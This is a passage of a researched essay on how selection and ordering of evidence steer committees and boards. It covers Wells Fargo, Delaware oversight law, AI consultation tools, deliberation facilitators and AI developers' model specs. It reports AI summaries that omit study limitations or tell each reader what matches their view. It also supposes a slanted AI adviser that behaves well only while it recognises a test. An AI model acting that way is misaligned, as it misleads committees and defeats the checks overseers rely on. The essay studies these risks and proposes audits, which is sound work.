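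Wells Fargo fits the model loosely. Stumpf, who admired Tolstedt and was slow to criticise her, knew roughly how many people the bank was dismissing and did little about it. Hernandez's committee wanted to act but didn't know how many there were. In the model, though, the board can learn only from the chief executive. If the strict board in the example could get the information elsewhere, shareholders would gain 5 + 6 = 11 points, more than with either board in the table. Wells Fargo's directors had another source, the head of the internal investigations unit, who could have given them the total in one conversation.

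### The duty to set up a reporting system

Company law gives directors some reason to look for such sources. Wells Fargo and OpenAI, like many large American companies, are Delaware corporations. Since a 1996 ruling involving the health company Caremark, Delaware's courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them important information, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. If directors fail to do this, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf.

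For years courts dismissed most such suits early. An exception was *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), about Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Its board had no committee for food safety and no regular schedule for discussing it. Managers had received worrying test results, but according to the minutes, directors heard favourable news. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only food.

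In 2021 a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that employees' safety complaints reached managers but not directors. Both courts were deciding whether the suits could continue, so they took the allegations as true. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

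A plaintiff could argue that model safety is as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice-cream maker. But the duty requires only a genuine effort to set up a reporting channel, and a board can meet it even if managers send very little through that channel. Wells Fargo had a risk committee, quarterly risk reports and a rating for sales practices, so its shareholders relied mainly on the warnings that directors had allegedly ignored. In November 2023, OpenAI's controlling nonprofit had no shareholders to bring such a suit.

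### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some proposals from 2026 would let outsiders see for themselves what AI companies are doing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined legislation that includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories, and that would let the government block risky training. Such a law would cover Anthropic, so Amodei has a stake in its details.

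Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three federal proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government stop dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

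An evaluator with access to a company's own records could find what managers leave out of a summary. At Wells Fargo, that would have meant reading the investigators' database as well as the memorandum. But an evaluator who reports to the government may not inform the directors, who may then know only what managers tell them about the findings. A law could require the evaluator to send the same findings to the board.

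Access alone is also not enough. The OCC, Wells Fargo's regulator, already kept examiners at the bank. Its own 2017 review, *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo*, found that in January 2010 the examiners knew of 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the sales incentives. When they asked Tolstedt about the complaints, she said there were so many because the bank's culture encouraged people to complain. The reviewers found no sign that the examiners had looked into the cause.

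## AI systems that summarise evidence and guide discussion for committees

At Wells Fargo, managers and lawyers decided which numbers reached the directors. AI systems now do some of this work for governments and companies by sorting public comments, drafting briefing notes and summarising board papers. In experiments, they also run the discussion.

### Where AI already prepares the papers

The best-documented use of these systems is in public consultations. The UK government runs about 500 a year, and officials spend around 75,000 days analysing the replies, according to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025). The government's *Evaluation report* on its tool, Consult, describes how a language model proposes a list of themes, the policy team edits and approves it, and the model then sorts every response into one or more themes.

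Consult's first live test was a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) found it generally good at matching responses to themes. Staff who read all 2,000 responses agreed with the tool most of the time, and PublicTechnology reported that the differences had a "negligible" effect on how the themes ranked. Consult later grouped more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours. *Government-Built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days* (Horton, 2025) reports that the review informed the decision to abolish the regulator, Ofwat.

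The government plans to offer the tool to all departments in 2027. The tool's sign-up page, *Consult* (2026), has a waiting list. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) evaluation* covers a similar system, and *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (MHCLG, 2026) describes a pilot by the housing ministry.

The Scottish check covered how responses were sorted into themes, but the choice of themes also affects the summary. Suppose 350 people write that a new bypass would save time, 300 that it would be noisy and 250 that it would pollute the air. Saving time comes first if the three themes are separate, but merging noise and pollution into "environment" could put that theme first, with as many as 550 responses. Checkers who use the same list as the tool would not notice the effect of the merger. The policy team's control of the list protects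 against the model's mistakes, but it also lets a department decide how to group objections to its own plan.

The use of AI in briefing notes is harder to trace. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that Redbox, a chatbot for British officials, had over 6,000 users in summer 2025, before the government shut it down in favour of commercial products. Such tools can write an answer as a cabinet note. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends an hour or two a day with a chatbot to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

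Some company directors also use chatbots. INSEAD Knowledge's *How forward-thinking boards are using AI* describes a Swiss chair who runs board papers through ChatGPT to find questions and options for discussion. An Austrian chair asked a model to simulate scenarios for an acquisition, which helped the board decide that the deal was too risky. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Kazakhstan's national wealth fund announced an AI system as a voting member of its board.

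### What the system retrieves

An AI system that searches for evidence influences its readers through the results it selects. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), researchers gave people AI search results either for or against ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. The one-sided results strongly affected people's opinions of ranked-choice voting, and a flattering tone had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew about the voting method were harder to sway. The experiment tested individuals on an unfamiliar policy, so its findings are more relevant to a town council facing a technical question than to a panel of specialists.

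To choose between sources, a system also has to assess their credibility. AlgorithmWatch asked a model to rate an argument for nuclear power, changing only the organisation it was attributed to. The argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when attributed to a university research institute and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's explanation was that the foundation was unlikely to hold this view.

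An argument is often more persuasive when it goes against the speaker's own side, as the drug industry representative's objection did at the aducanumab hearing. A summary that played down such testimony would deprive a committee of some of its most useful evidence.

### What it leaves out

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, studied one kind of omission. Suppose a paper reports that a drug helped 60 per cent of the patients in a trial, and a summary says that the drug helps patients. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for summaries that dropped a quantity like this, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. These are some of the results for 100 medical abstracts, of which 20 per cent contained such a broad conclusion to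 begin with:

| Model | Broad conclusions, plain request | Broad conclusions, request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Three of these four models did worse when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical publication. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. The difference in the share of summaries with a broad conclusion is smaller than that. For example, if 30 per cent of the experts' summaries had one, about 68 per cent of the models' would.

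The percentages describe models that are now old. Changing the tense is also a minor error, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. But a committee often needs to know a study's limits more than its headline finding, as the aducanumab panel did.

*Can AI Actually Understand Independent Evidence?* (CGIAR IAES, 2026) reports a smaller test of newer tools. The evaluation service of CGIAR, an international partnership for agricultural research, wanted to know whether chatbots could summarise its evidence for particular donors. It gave ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot six documents and a brief on each of four donors, and a team member scored the summaries. Claude did best on accuracy, while a third of ChatGPT's summaries needed substantial revision. All three chatbots did worst on the complex country studies, apparently because they oversimplified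 the details.

The ranking of the chatbots deserves little weight because it rests on one scorer and one set of prompts. Summaries earned points for reflecting the donor's priorities and language, which is helpful to a donor who decides alone. If the four donors then met to make a joint decision, each would arrive with a different selection from the same evidence, like the members of the clinic board in the hidden profile example.

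Newer models can assess evidence well. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that models rated the strength of research on microbes and cancer much as experts did. But when asked for a study's limitations, the models tended to name the same ones, while the experts each named different ones. A panel that replaced three experts with three models would therefore probably hear about fewer problems.

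Summaries of public opinion can also underrepresent unusual views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models represented the opinions of Americans, some of whom thought that most people disagreed with them. Every model represented these people less well. The gap reached 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a question about tariffs but was only about 0.02 for one about AI in daily life. When the researchers divided the opinions at random, the gap almost vanished. The scores came from another model that agreed only moderately with human raters, so the consistent direction of the gap is better evidence than its exact size.

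Models omit much more when they stand in for the public. *DOCKET* (2026) compared model-written comments on proposed US regulations with real ones. Sixty per cent of the models' claims concerned procedure, compared with 16 per cent of people's, and less than 1 per cent of the models' claims drew on experience. The real comments covered more because groups cared about different things. Industry, for example, cared about costs, and unions cared about safety.

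Models may be more useful for helping people make their own case. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) suggests that they could help people who struggle with institutional language by turning their personal stories into structured arguments that officials know how to use.

### How it orders and words the rest

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) measured how selecting information, without adding any, affects attitudes. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that drew only on these results but covered only the benefits or only the harms.

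| Shift towards the summary's side, on a six-point scale | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
| View of a policy to restrict it | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.34 |

Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle had a further effect on attitudes, but no clear effect on intentions or policy views. People with and without a summary spent about the same time on the page, so extra reading does not explain the results.

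Participants decided alone after a few minutes with a page they could not click on. To see what the result might mean for a vote, suppose panel members in general would otherwise be evenly split on a restriction, with their opinions spread along a bell curve. A shift as large as the harm summary's effect on policy views would put about 59 per cent of them on one side. If they voted independently, a majority of a five-member panel would take that side about 67 per cent of the time. Real members might read more and argue about it, which could shrink the effect or leave it much the same, as happened in the framing experiments.

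It is unclear whether telling members to distrust AI would help. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted AI more tended to move further towards the summary, but in the experiment on ranked-choice voting, trust in AI made people less susceptible to the one-sided results.

The form of a summary also matters. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, showed 144 people simulated online discussions. Seeing the percentages of commenters who agreed or disagreed moved readers towards the majority view. Written summaries made polarised discussions look more balanced than they were, and readers changed their minds less. Whoever writes a consultation report has to choose between these forms, and either can affect readers' views.

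The order in which a model receives material may matter less. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study of 18 models as evidence that order affects the summary, but the study's current version finds no meaningful effect.

A reader's own prompt can also slant the answer. AlgorithmWatch had a model reply to two emails asking which position on regulating AI the evidence most strongly supported. One was from the office of a centre-left German politician and the other from the office of a centre-right one. The first reply favoured strong regulation and the second favoured caution about regulation, each with "medium confidence". AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also expressed opposite worries, so the change of politician may not be the only cause. Not every such change altered the answer. If two members of a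 committee prepared this way, each would come to the meeting believing that an impartial reading of the evidence supported their side.

### Slant without an aim

None of these studies shows a system trying to bring about a particular decision. Xu and colleagues told the model which side to take. The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested broadened conclusions from many areas of science. AlgorithmWatch's model gave each office an answer that matched the office's stated view.

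A bias that doesn't favour any particular outcome can mislead a committee just as badly as one that does, but it is easier to guard against. If a model regularly leaves out the limitations of studies, members can learn to ask for them. A system that favoured one outcome might leave out limitations only for the studies that support that outcome, then do the reverse the next month, so members would have no consistent pattern to correct for.

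Many committees may rely on the same few AI models. AlgorithmWatch warns that officials could mistake similar chatbot answers for a consensus among colleagues.

### Whom it prompts to speak

All the experiments so far tested individuals or the models themselves, but *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested groups. In this study, 281 groups of five had ten minutes to discuss by text which of three invented cities to choose for a sporting event. The task was a hidden profile, in which the 30 facts together favoured one city but each member's share of them favoured another.

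Some groups had no help, some saw a message encouraging everyone to share what they knew, and others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or OpenAI's GPT-4o. Neither kind of facilitator had any of the facts. Their job was to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of pros and cons.

| Help | Everyone contributed a new fact | Chose the best city | Would have chosen it by adding up the pros and cons they mentioned |
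|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% | 60% |
| Message | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 23% | 63% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. They did this without sending more messages. This is useful because a fact that only one member knows is lost if that member stays silent. But the human facilitators were ordinary participants, so the study does not show that a model would do better than an experienced chair.

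The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. The differences in the last two columns could all be due to chance, and with about 70 groups of each kind, the study was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. At least 40 per cent of the GPT-4o groups had mentioned enough facts to identify the best city and still chose another. Members seemed to give more weight to facts about the city they had favoured at the start. A facilitator that helps members compare the options step by step might do better than one that only collects facts.

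GPT-4o addressed a member by name in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for the human facilitators. Some participants said that this got quiet people talking, while others felt singled out. Calling on people by name also gives the facilitator some influence over which facts come up. In the clinic example, all three scattered facts came up less than 3 per cent of the time. If a facilitator called on all three members and doubled each one's chance of mentioning their fact, to 60 per cent, all three facts would come up about 22 per cent of the time. If it called on only two, that would fall to about 11 per cent, although the transcript would still show only polite invitations to speak.

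### Advice from several AI systems

A committee worried about one model's slant might consult several. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people, who each decided alone. They made 50 predictions about strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether people on a speed date would want to meet again. They then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and could change their answers. The advisers were simple statistical models that were right 70 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

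Three advisers helped more than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, average accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent. Five advisers brought no further gain.

Whether the advisers agreed mattered a great deal. The table shows how often people with three advisers kept a correct first answer when most or all of the advisers were wrong:

| Task | All three advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
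|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting adviser made people much more willing to trust their own correct judgement. But unanimous advice helped people who started with the wrong answer. When judging incomes, they switched to the right answer 90 per cent of the time when all three advisers gave it, compared with 46 per cent when only two did.

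Following a unanimous panel is sensible if its members make mistakes independently. Three independent advisers who are each wrong 30 per cent of the time would all be wrong less than 3 per cent of the time. Advisers that learned from the same data will share mistakes more often, as the models that named the same limitations in cancer research probably did. Committee members who all consult the same panel before a meeting could then arrive with the same wrong answer, and no one would dispute it.

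### Drafting a statement that a group can accept

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes statements of a group's shared position. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports the developers' tests of AI mediation with 5,734 participants, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. Many participants also changed their views, and groups ended up less divided.

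Members first write down their opinions. One model drafts a set of possible group statements, perhaps 32, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to simulate an election. Members then rank the leading statements and criticise the winner, and the system revises it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed most to the system's success.

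The machine therefore acts as an agenda setter, because it chooses which statements the group considers, using predicted rankings rather than members' votes. Its counting rule picks a Condorcet winner if the predicted rankings contain one. With the grant committee's rankings from the first section, the rule would produce a three-way tie, and another method would have to break it.

The choice of counting rule can also change the result. Suppose three members would rate one statement 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and would each rate another 6. The first has the higher total, but the second is better for the least satisfied member. An earlier version of the machine could use either standard. Tessler and colleagues, some of whom built the machine, consider this an advantage because the rule is explicit and a group can change it. A human mediator also weighs people's views but rarely states a formula.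 The predictions used in the election are harder to inspect than the rule.

In the 2024 experiments, the first statements gave majority and minority views roughly their proper weight, but the revised statements gave minority views too much. The study of 18 models showed the opposite bias, so neither finding applies to AI summaries in general.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that a machine built to maximise agreement may work against deliberation, and that Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus. An oversight body has a practical reason to share this concern, because a statement that all eleven members can accept may leave out an objection that one of them would have put in a dissent.

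### Simulated boards

The most favourable result for AI comes from an exercise by researchers at the business schools Wharton and INSEAD. They had a simulated board of AI agents and groups of people discuss the same business case, and evaluators judged both on eight criteria. According to INSEAD's *Can AI boards outperform human ones?*, the AI board did significantly better on the quality of its decisions, its use of evidence, inclusivity and planning, while the human groups lost focus, kept returning to the same points and overlooked data.

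These failings are common on real boards, so the result is encouraging. In IoD's *Aye robot your new colleagues might be more firmware than flesh*, Stanislav Shekshnia, one of the lead researchers, suggested that AI could narrow the gap between what managers and directors know. Directors often lack the time to study the long packs they receive before meetings, and a model can read them in full.

However, both sides in the exercise worked from the same prepared case, while a real board depends on managers for the facts. A model might well have found the sales abuses in the long reports to Wells Fargo's audit committee. But it could not have given the risk committee the number of employees the bank had dismissed, because the memorandum left that figure out.

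## Why tests of single messages miss selection and ordering

The simplest way to test an adviser, human or AI, is to read its messages one at a time and ask whether each is false, misleading or pushy. Much of the influence described so far would pass this test. The figure of 230 that Wells Fargo's risk committee received was accurate but incomplete, and a chair who announces that the first vote will be between B and C makes no claim that could be false. Testing single messages seems natural partly because philosophers, lawmakers and AI developers mostly think of manipulation as something one party does to one person.

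### Four accounts of manipulation

Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case if it worked the way people imagine, but few real tactics bypass reason completely. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offered a looser version, in which manipulation is influence the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this leaves out nagging, which is hard to miss.

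Others treat manipulation as trickery. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, a manipulator can trick someone into holding a false belief, feeling an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or paying too much attention to a minor point. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account but argues against it.

Peer pressure and nagging don't have to trick anyone, so some philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor would be upset if he refused.

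Michael Klenk (2022) focuses instead on the influencer's attitude. In his view, a manipulator uses a method of influence without caring whether it shows the other person a reason to do what the manipulator wants.

Philosophers recognise that selecting true facts can be manipulative. The encyclopedia raises this worry even about nutrition labels, which may lead shoppers to think about health instead of taste. But its examples nearly always involve one influencer and one target, and the accounts don't fit a voting group well. Even if Ito, Khan and Lund, the members of the grant committee, knew the order of votes, believed nothing false and felt no pressure, the chair would still determine the winner by setting the order. Klenk's account comes closest to covering this case, since the order gives nobody a reason to prefer project A. But each member's own ranking of the projects gave him or her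 a reason for every vote.

### Six studies out of twenty

Suppose 20 equally strong studies bear on a proposal, with 10 in favour and 10 against. An adviser forwards six of the favourable studies to a committee. Each is genuine and relevant, and the adviser summarises it accurately.

A committee member starts with even odds that the proposal is good. Each favourable study doubles those odds and each opposing study halves them. If the member takes the six favourable studies for a fair sample, the odds double six times to 64 to 1, or more than 98 per cent confidence. The full set of studies would leave the odds at 1 to 1. Discussion is unlikely to correct the mistake, because everyone on the committee has read the same six studies.

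Each of the six messages would pass a test for falsehood or deception, and a checker who read all six together would also find nothing wrong. The member has made a wrong assumption about how the adviser chose the messages. In the theory of designed tests, by contrast, readers know how the sponsor produced the evidence and take that into account.

Suppose that a study favours the proposal two-thirds of the time if the proposal is good and one-third of the time if it is bad, independently of the other studies, so that each favourable study doubles the odds that the proposal is good. An adviser who forwards six favourable studies whenever six exist can nearly always do so if the proposal is good, but can also do so about 70 per cent of the time if it is bad. A member who knew the adviser's habit would therefore go from even odds to only about 1.4 to 1, rather than the 64 to 1 that six doublings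 would give.

The trickery account can cover this case if applied to the whole brief, provided the adviser meant the committee to take the six studies as typical. Anne Barnhill has suggested that, for many practical purposes, identifying what people object to in an influence matters more than agreeing on a definition of manipulation. In this case, the objectionable feature is an unrepresentative selection given to people who assume it is representative.

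### What the rules cover

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does mention groups. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons". The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

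An AI system that sent the six studies might meet these conditions if the proposal were for a dangerous drug, but significant harm would be hard to show if it were for a library. The article applies even less well to the order of votes. Members of the grant committee are equally well informed under every order, and only the way their votes combine changes. The article also requires a comparison with what people would otherwise have decided, and for that committee this depends on which other order is used for the comparison.

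AI developers' own rules deal with selection more directly. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the February 2025 version barred models from steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting important perspectives. A model asked about taxation, for instance, had to give arguments on both sides. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) made a broader commitment, ruling out the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy.

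OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Two of them apply to briefings. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises them as requirements that a model must be honest and open about its knowledge, actions and doubts, and must support human agency by making people better able to understand their options and decide for themselves. A model could send the six studies without saying anything untrue about what it knows, but it would do worse on the second value, because committee members who have never heard of the ten opposing studies are less able to choose. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the new version similar overall to the old one, with the most basic commitments unchanged.

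Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. But under the constitution's January 2026 version, deliberately creating a false impression through technically true statements or selective framing also counts as deception.

A more serious gap is that these rules mainly protect whoever is talking to the model. Suppose a manager asks a model for the strongest case for a proposal, receives the six favourable studies and passes them to the board. The model has done what the manager intended and has not misled the manager, who knows the brief is one-sided. But the rules do little to protect the board, which never spoke to the model.

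Something similar can happen when a company builds its own briefing tool on a developer's model. OpenAI's 2025 document acknowledges that users may not see the instructions such a company gives the model, and that users and the company may want different things. In March 2026 OpenAI repeated a promise never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that promise doesn't cover other companies' tools. The February 2025 rules forbade those companies from presenting a model as neutral while secretly using it to push an agenda, but the ban could be enforced only if someone noticed a violation.

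A requirement added in October 2026 could help when a board oversees AI. Mowshowitz reports that models must now actively support human oversight of themselves and flag any sign that this oversight has been compromised. A model drafting papers for its supervisors would have a reason to tell them what a manager had asked it to leave out.

Developers tend to score these rules one exchange at a time. In February 2025, OpenAI described using a set of prompts to test how well its models followed each principle. Scoring single exchanges works well for the taxation question, because a grader already knows roughly what the missing arguments are. A grader shown the six studies would have to know about the other fourteen to notice the omission. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) found that AI judges missed slanted advice when they could not see the sources behind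 it.

### Auditing the whole selection

An auditor who has all 20 studies can see the problem. Of the 38,760 possible sets of six studies, 210 contain only favourable ones, so a random choice would produce an all-favourable set like the adviser's about 0.5 per cent of the time.

A more careful adviser might forward four favourable studies and two opposing ones. A trusting reader would still reach odds of 4 to 1. But a random choice of six studies would be at least this favourable 31 per cent of the time, so an auditor could conclude nothing from a single brief. If the adviser did the same in ten briefs on ten similar questions, each time favouring what the same company wanted, 40 of the 60 studies would be favourable. Random choices would reach that total only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

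In theory, the same method works for the order of votes. With the grant committee's rankings and sincere voters, only one of the three possible orders leads to project A, so a chair drawing lots would pick it a third of the time. If one chair led six committees with preferences like these, and each used the only order that produced the chair's preferred result, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 729. But the auditor would need to know how every member ranked every option. The auditor can't learn this from the votes alone, and members may be reluctant to say.

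These calculations assume that all the studies are equally strong, but real studies vary in strength. A good adviser prefers large, well-designed studies, and if the six best happen to be favourable, forwarding those six is fair. A figure like 0.5 per cent is therefore a reason to ask how the adviser chose the studies, but it is far from proof of biased selection. To check the adviser's answer, the auditor could have someone rate the studies' quality before seeing their results.

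The auditor also needs the full set. This is easier with AI systems, because their operators can log every document a system retrieves, while few human advisers keep such a record. But the log omits studies that the search missed or that nobody carried out.

### Is there such a thing as a neutral brief?

The strongest objection to this argument is that every adviser has to choose what to pass on and what to put first. A doctor describing an operation, for example, must start with either the survival rate or the death rate. If every brief steers its readers, people who complain about steering may actually be objecting to the result.

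The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a version of this objection with a story about a crowded subway car. Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers on the way to a job interview, but this doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify deliberately choosing how to influence others to get one's way.

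This is convincing about intentions, but it doesn't settle what a fair brief would contain. Without the push, the rival would clearly have stayed on the train, but it can be much harder to say what a committee would have decided if nobody had steered it.

When a brief summarizes evidence, there is often a reasonable answer to what its readers should conclude. The 20 studies support even odds, so a fair brief would leave its readers close to even odds. Real evidence is less clear because experts disagree about how much weight each study deserves, as the FDA's statisticians and pharmacologists did over aducanumab. But people who disagree about whether the right odds are 1 to 1 or 3 to 1 can still agree that 64 to 1 is wrong.

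Whether the order of votes is manipulative depends on what the members want. If there is a Condorcet winner, as there was in the flying club, an agenda that defeats it leaves the group with an option that a majority would exchange for that winner. In the grant committee, every project loses to one of the others, and there is no normal order for the chair to depart from. The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed in 1980 that an influence is manipulative if it is deceptive and goes against the presumed will of the people subject to it. The grant committee's members have no collective will for the chair to go against, although each has an individual one.

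More information would not help Ito, Khan and Lund either. The new Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, says the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant facts, overlooked consequences or more time to think, without treating its prediction as the user's decision. That is a sensible baseline for one reader, but these three could read everything, think for a month and, as a group, still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

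The objection is partly right. When preferences run in a circle, nobody can accuse the chair of overriding what the group wanted. But members can still complain that one person chose the winner. By setting the order, the chair had more influence over the grant than any voter, despite having no vote. This complaint holds even if no result was the correct one, because it is about who decides.

### Checks that a committee can use

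One reply to the objection avoids the search for a perfect brief and asks whether the brief would have been different if the evidence had pointed the other way. Take an adviser who forwards six favourable studies whenever there are six:

| Favourable studies out of 20 | Odds that the full set supports | Favourable studies in a random six, on average | Favourable studies in this adviser's six |
|---|---|---|---|
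| 16 | 4,096 to 1 for the proposal | 4.8 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 to 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 256 to 1 against the proposal | 1.8 | 6 |

The committee receives the same kind of brief in all three cases, so it learns very little from the brief. This is close to what Klenk had in mind, because the adviser's method doesn't depend on whether there is good reason to approve the proposal.

An AI adviser is easier to test this way than a person, because a tester can rerun it without it remembering the first attempt. The tester could also reverse the findings of all 20 studies without changing their methods. A system that chose by quality would forward the same six studies as before, whereas a slanted one would switch to a different six. AlgorithmWatch's two emails from German politicians' offices were a rougher version of this test that changed the reader instead of the evidence.

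Believable altered studies take work to produce, and a system that recognised them as a test could behave well until the test ended. The method also misses faults that favour neither side, such as omitting every study's limitations, and any slant introduced earlier, when a sponsor decided which studies to run.

Members can check a brief with less work by sampling the studies the adviser left out. For the brief with six favourable studies, 10 of the 14 omitted studies oppose the proposal. A member who reads three of those 14 at random has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one opposing study, but the chance would still be 90 per cent after a balanced brief. Finding one therefore shows only that there is another side. To learn whether the brief was slanted, members have to compare the proportion of opposing studies in the brief with the proportion among the omitted studies, which takes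 a larger sample.

Sampling also depends on a complete list of what was available. At Wells Fargo, the number of dismissals missing from the board's papers was in an investigators' database, so a director sampling those papers at random would never have found it.

The committee could instead hear from a rival adviser. If one side forwards six favourable studies and the other forwards six opposing ones, members who treat the 12 as a fair sample arrive at even odds. That is correct when the full set is split 10 to 10. But if 14 studies favour the proposal and six oppose it, each adviser can still find six to forward, and members will again arrive at even odds when the full set supports odds of 256 to 1 in its favour. Requiring each side to state how many studies it found in each direction would help, and the other side would have good reason to check the count.

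Hearing from rival sides costs more, and the side with more money can usually afford a better brief. Rivals are also unlikely to raise questions that both would prefer to avoid. For example, two companies selling similar products may disagree about which is safer, but neither may discuss whether anyone should use either product.

A different remedy for that problem is to let the committee set its own questions. If the aducanumab panel's members had known that approval would depend on whether removing amyloid was likely to help patients, they might have asked about it. But part-time members need staff and time to prepare questions, and they can't ask about what they haven't thought of. Someone also has to decide which members' questions come first, so some of the agenda setter's power passes to the committee's chair.

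Drawing the order of votes by lot would take that power away from everyone. In the grant committee, with sincere voters, each project would then win a third of the time. This is easy to do, but it leaves the choice to luck, and it doesn't help if the problem is how someone has divided a decision into questions. If the three pilots choosing a fleet tossed a coin between the two agendas, the Condorcet winner would still lose half the time. They would do better to vote on whole fleets, two at a time.
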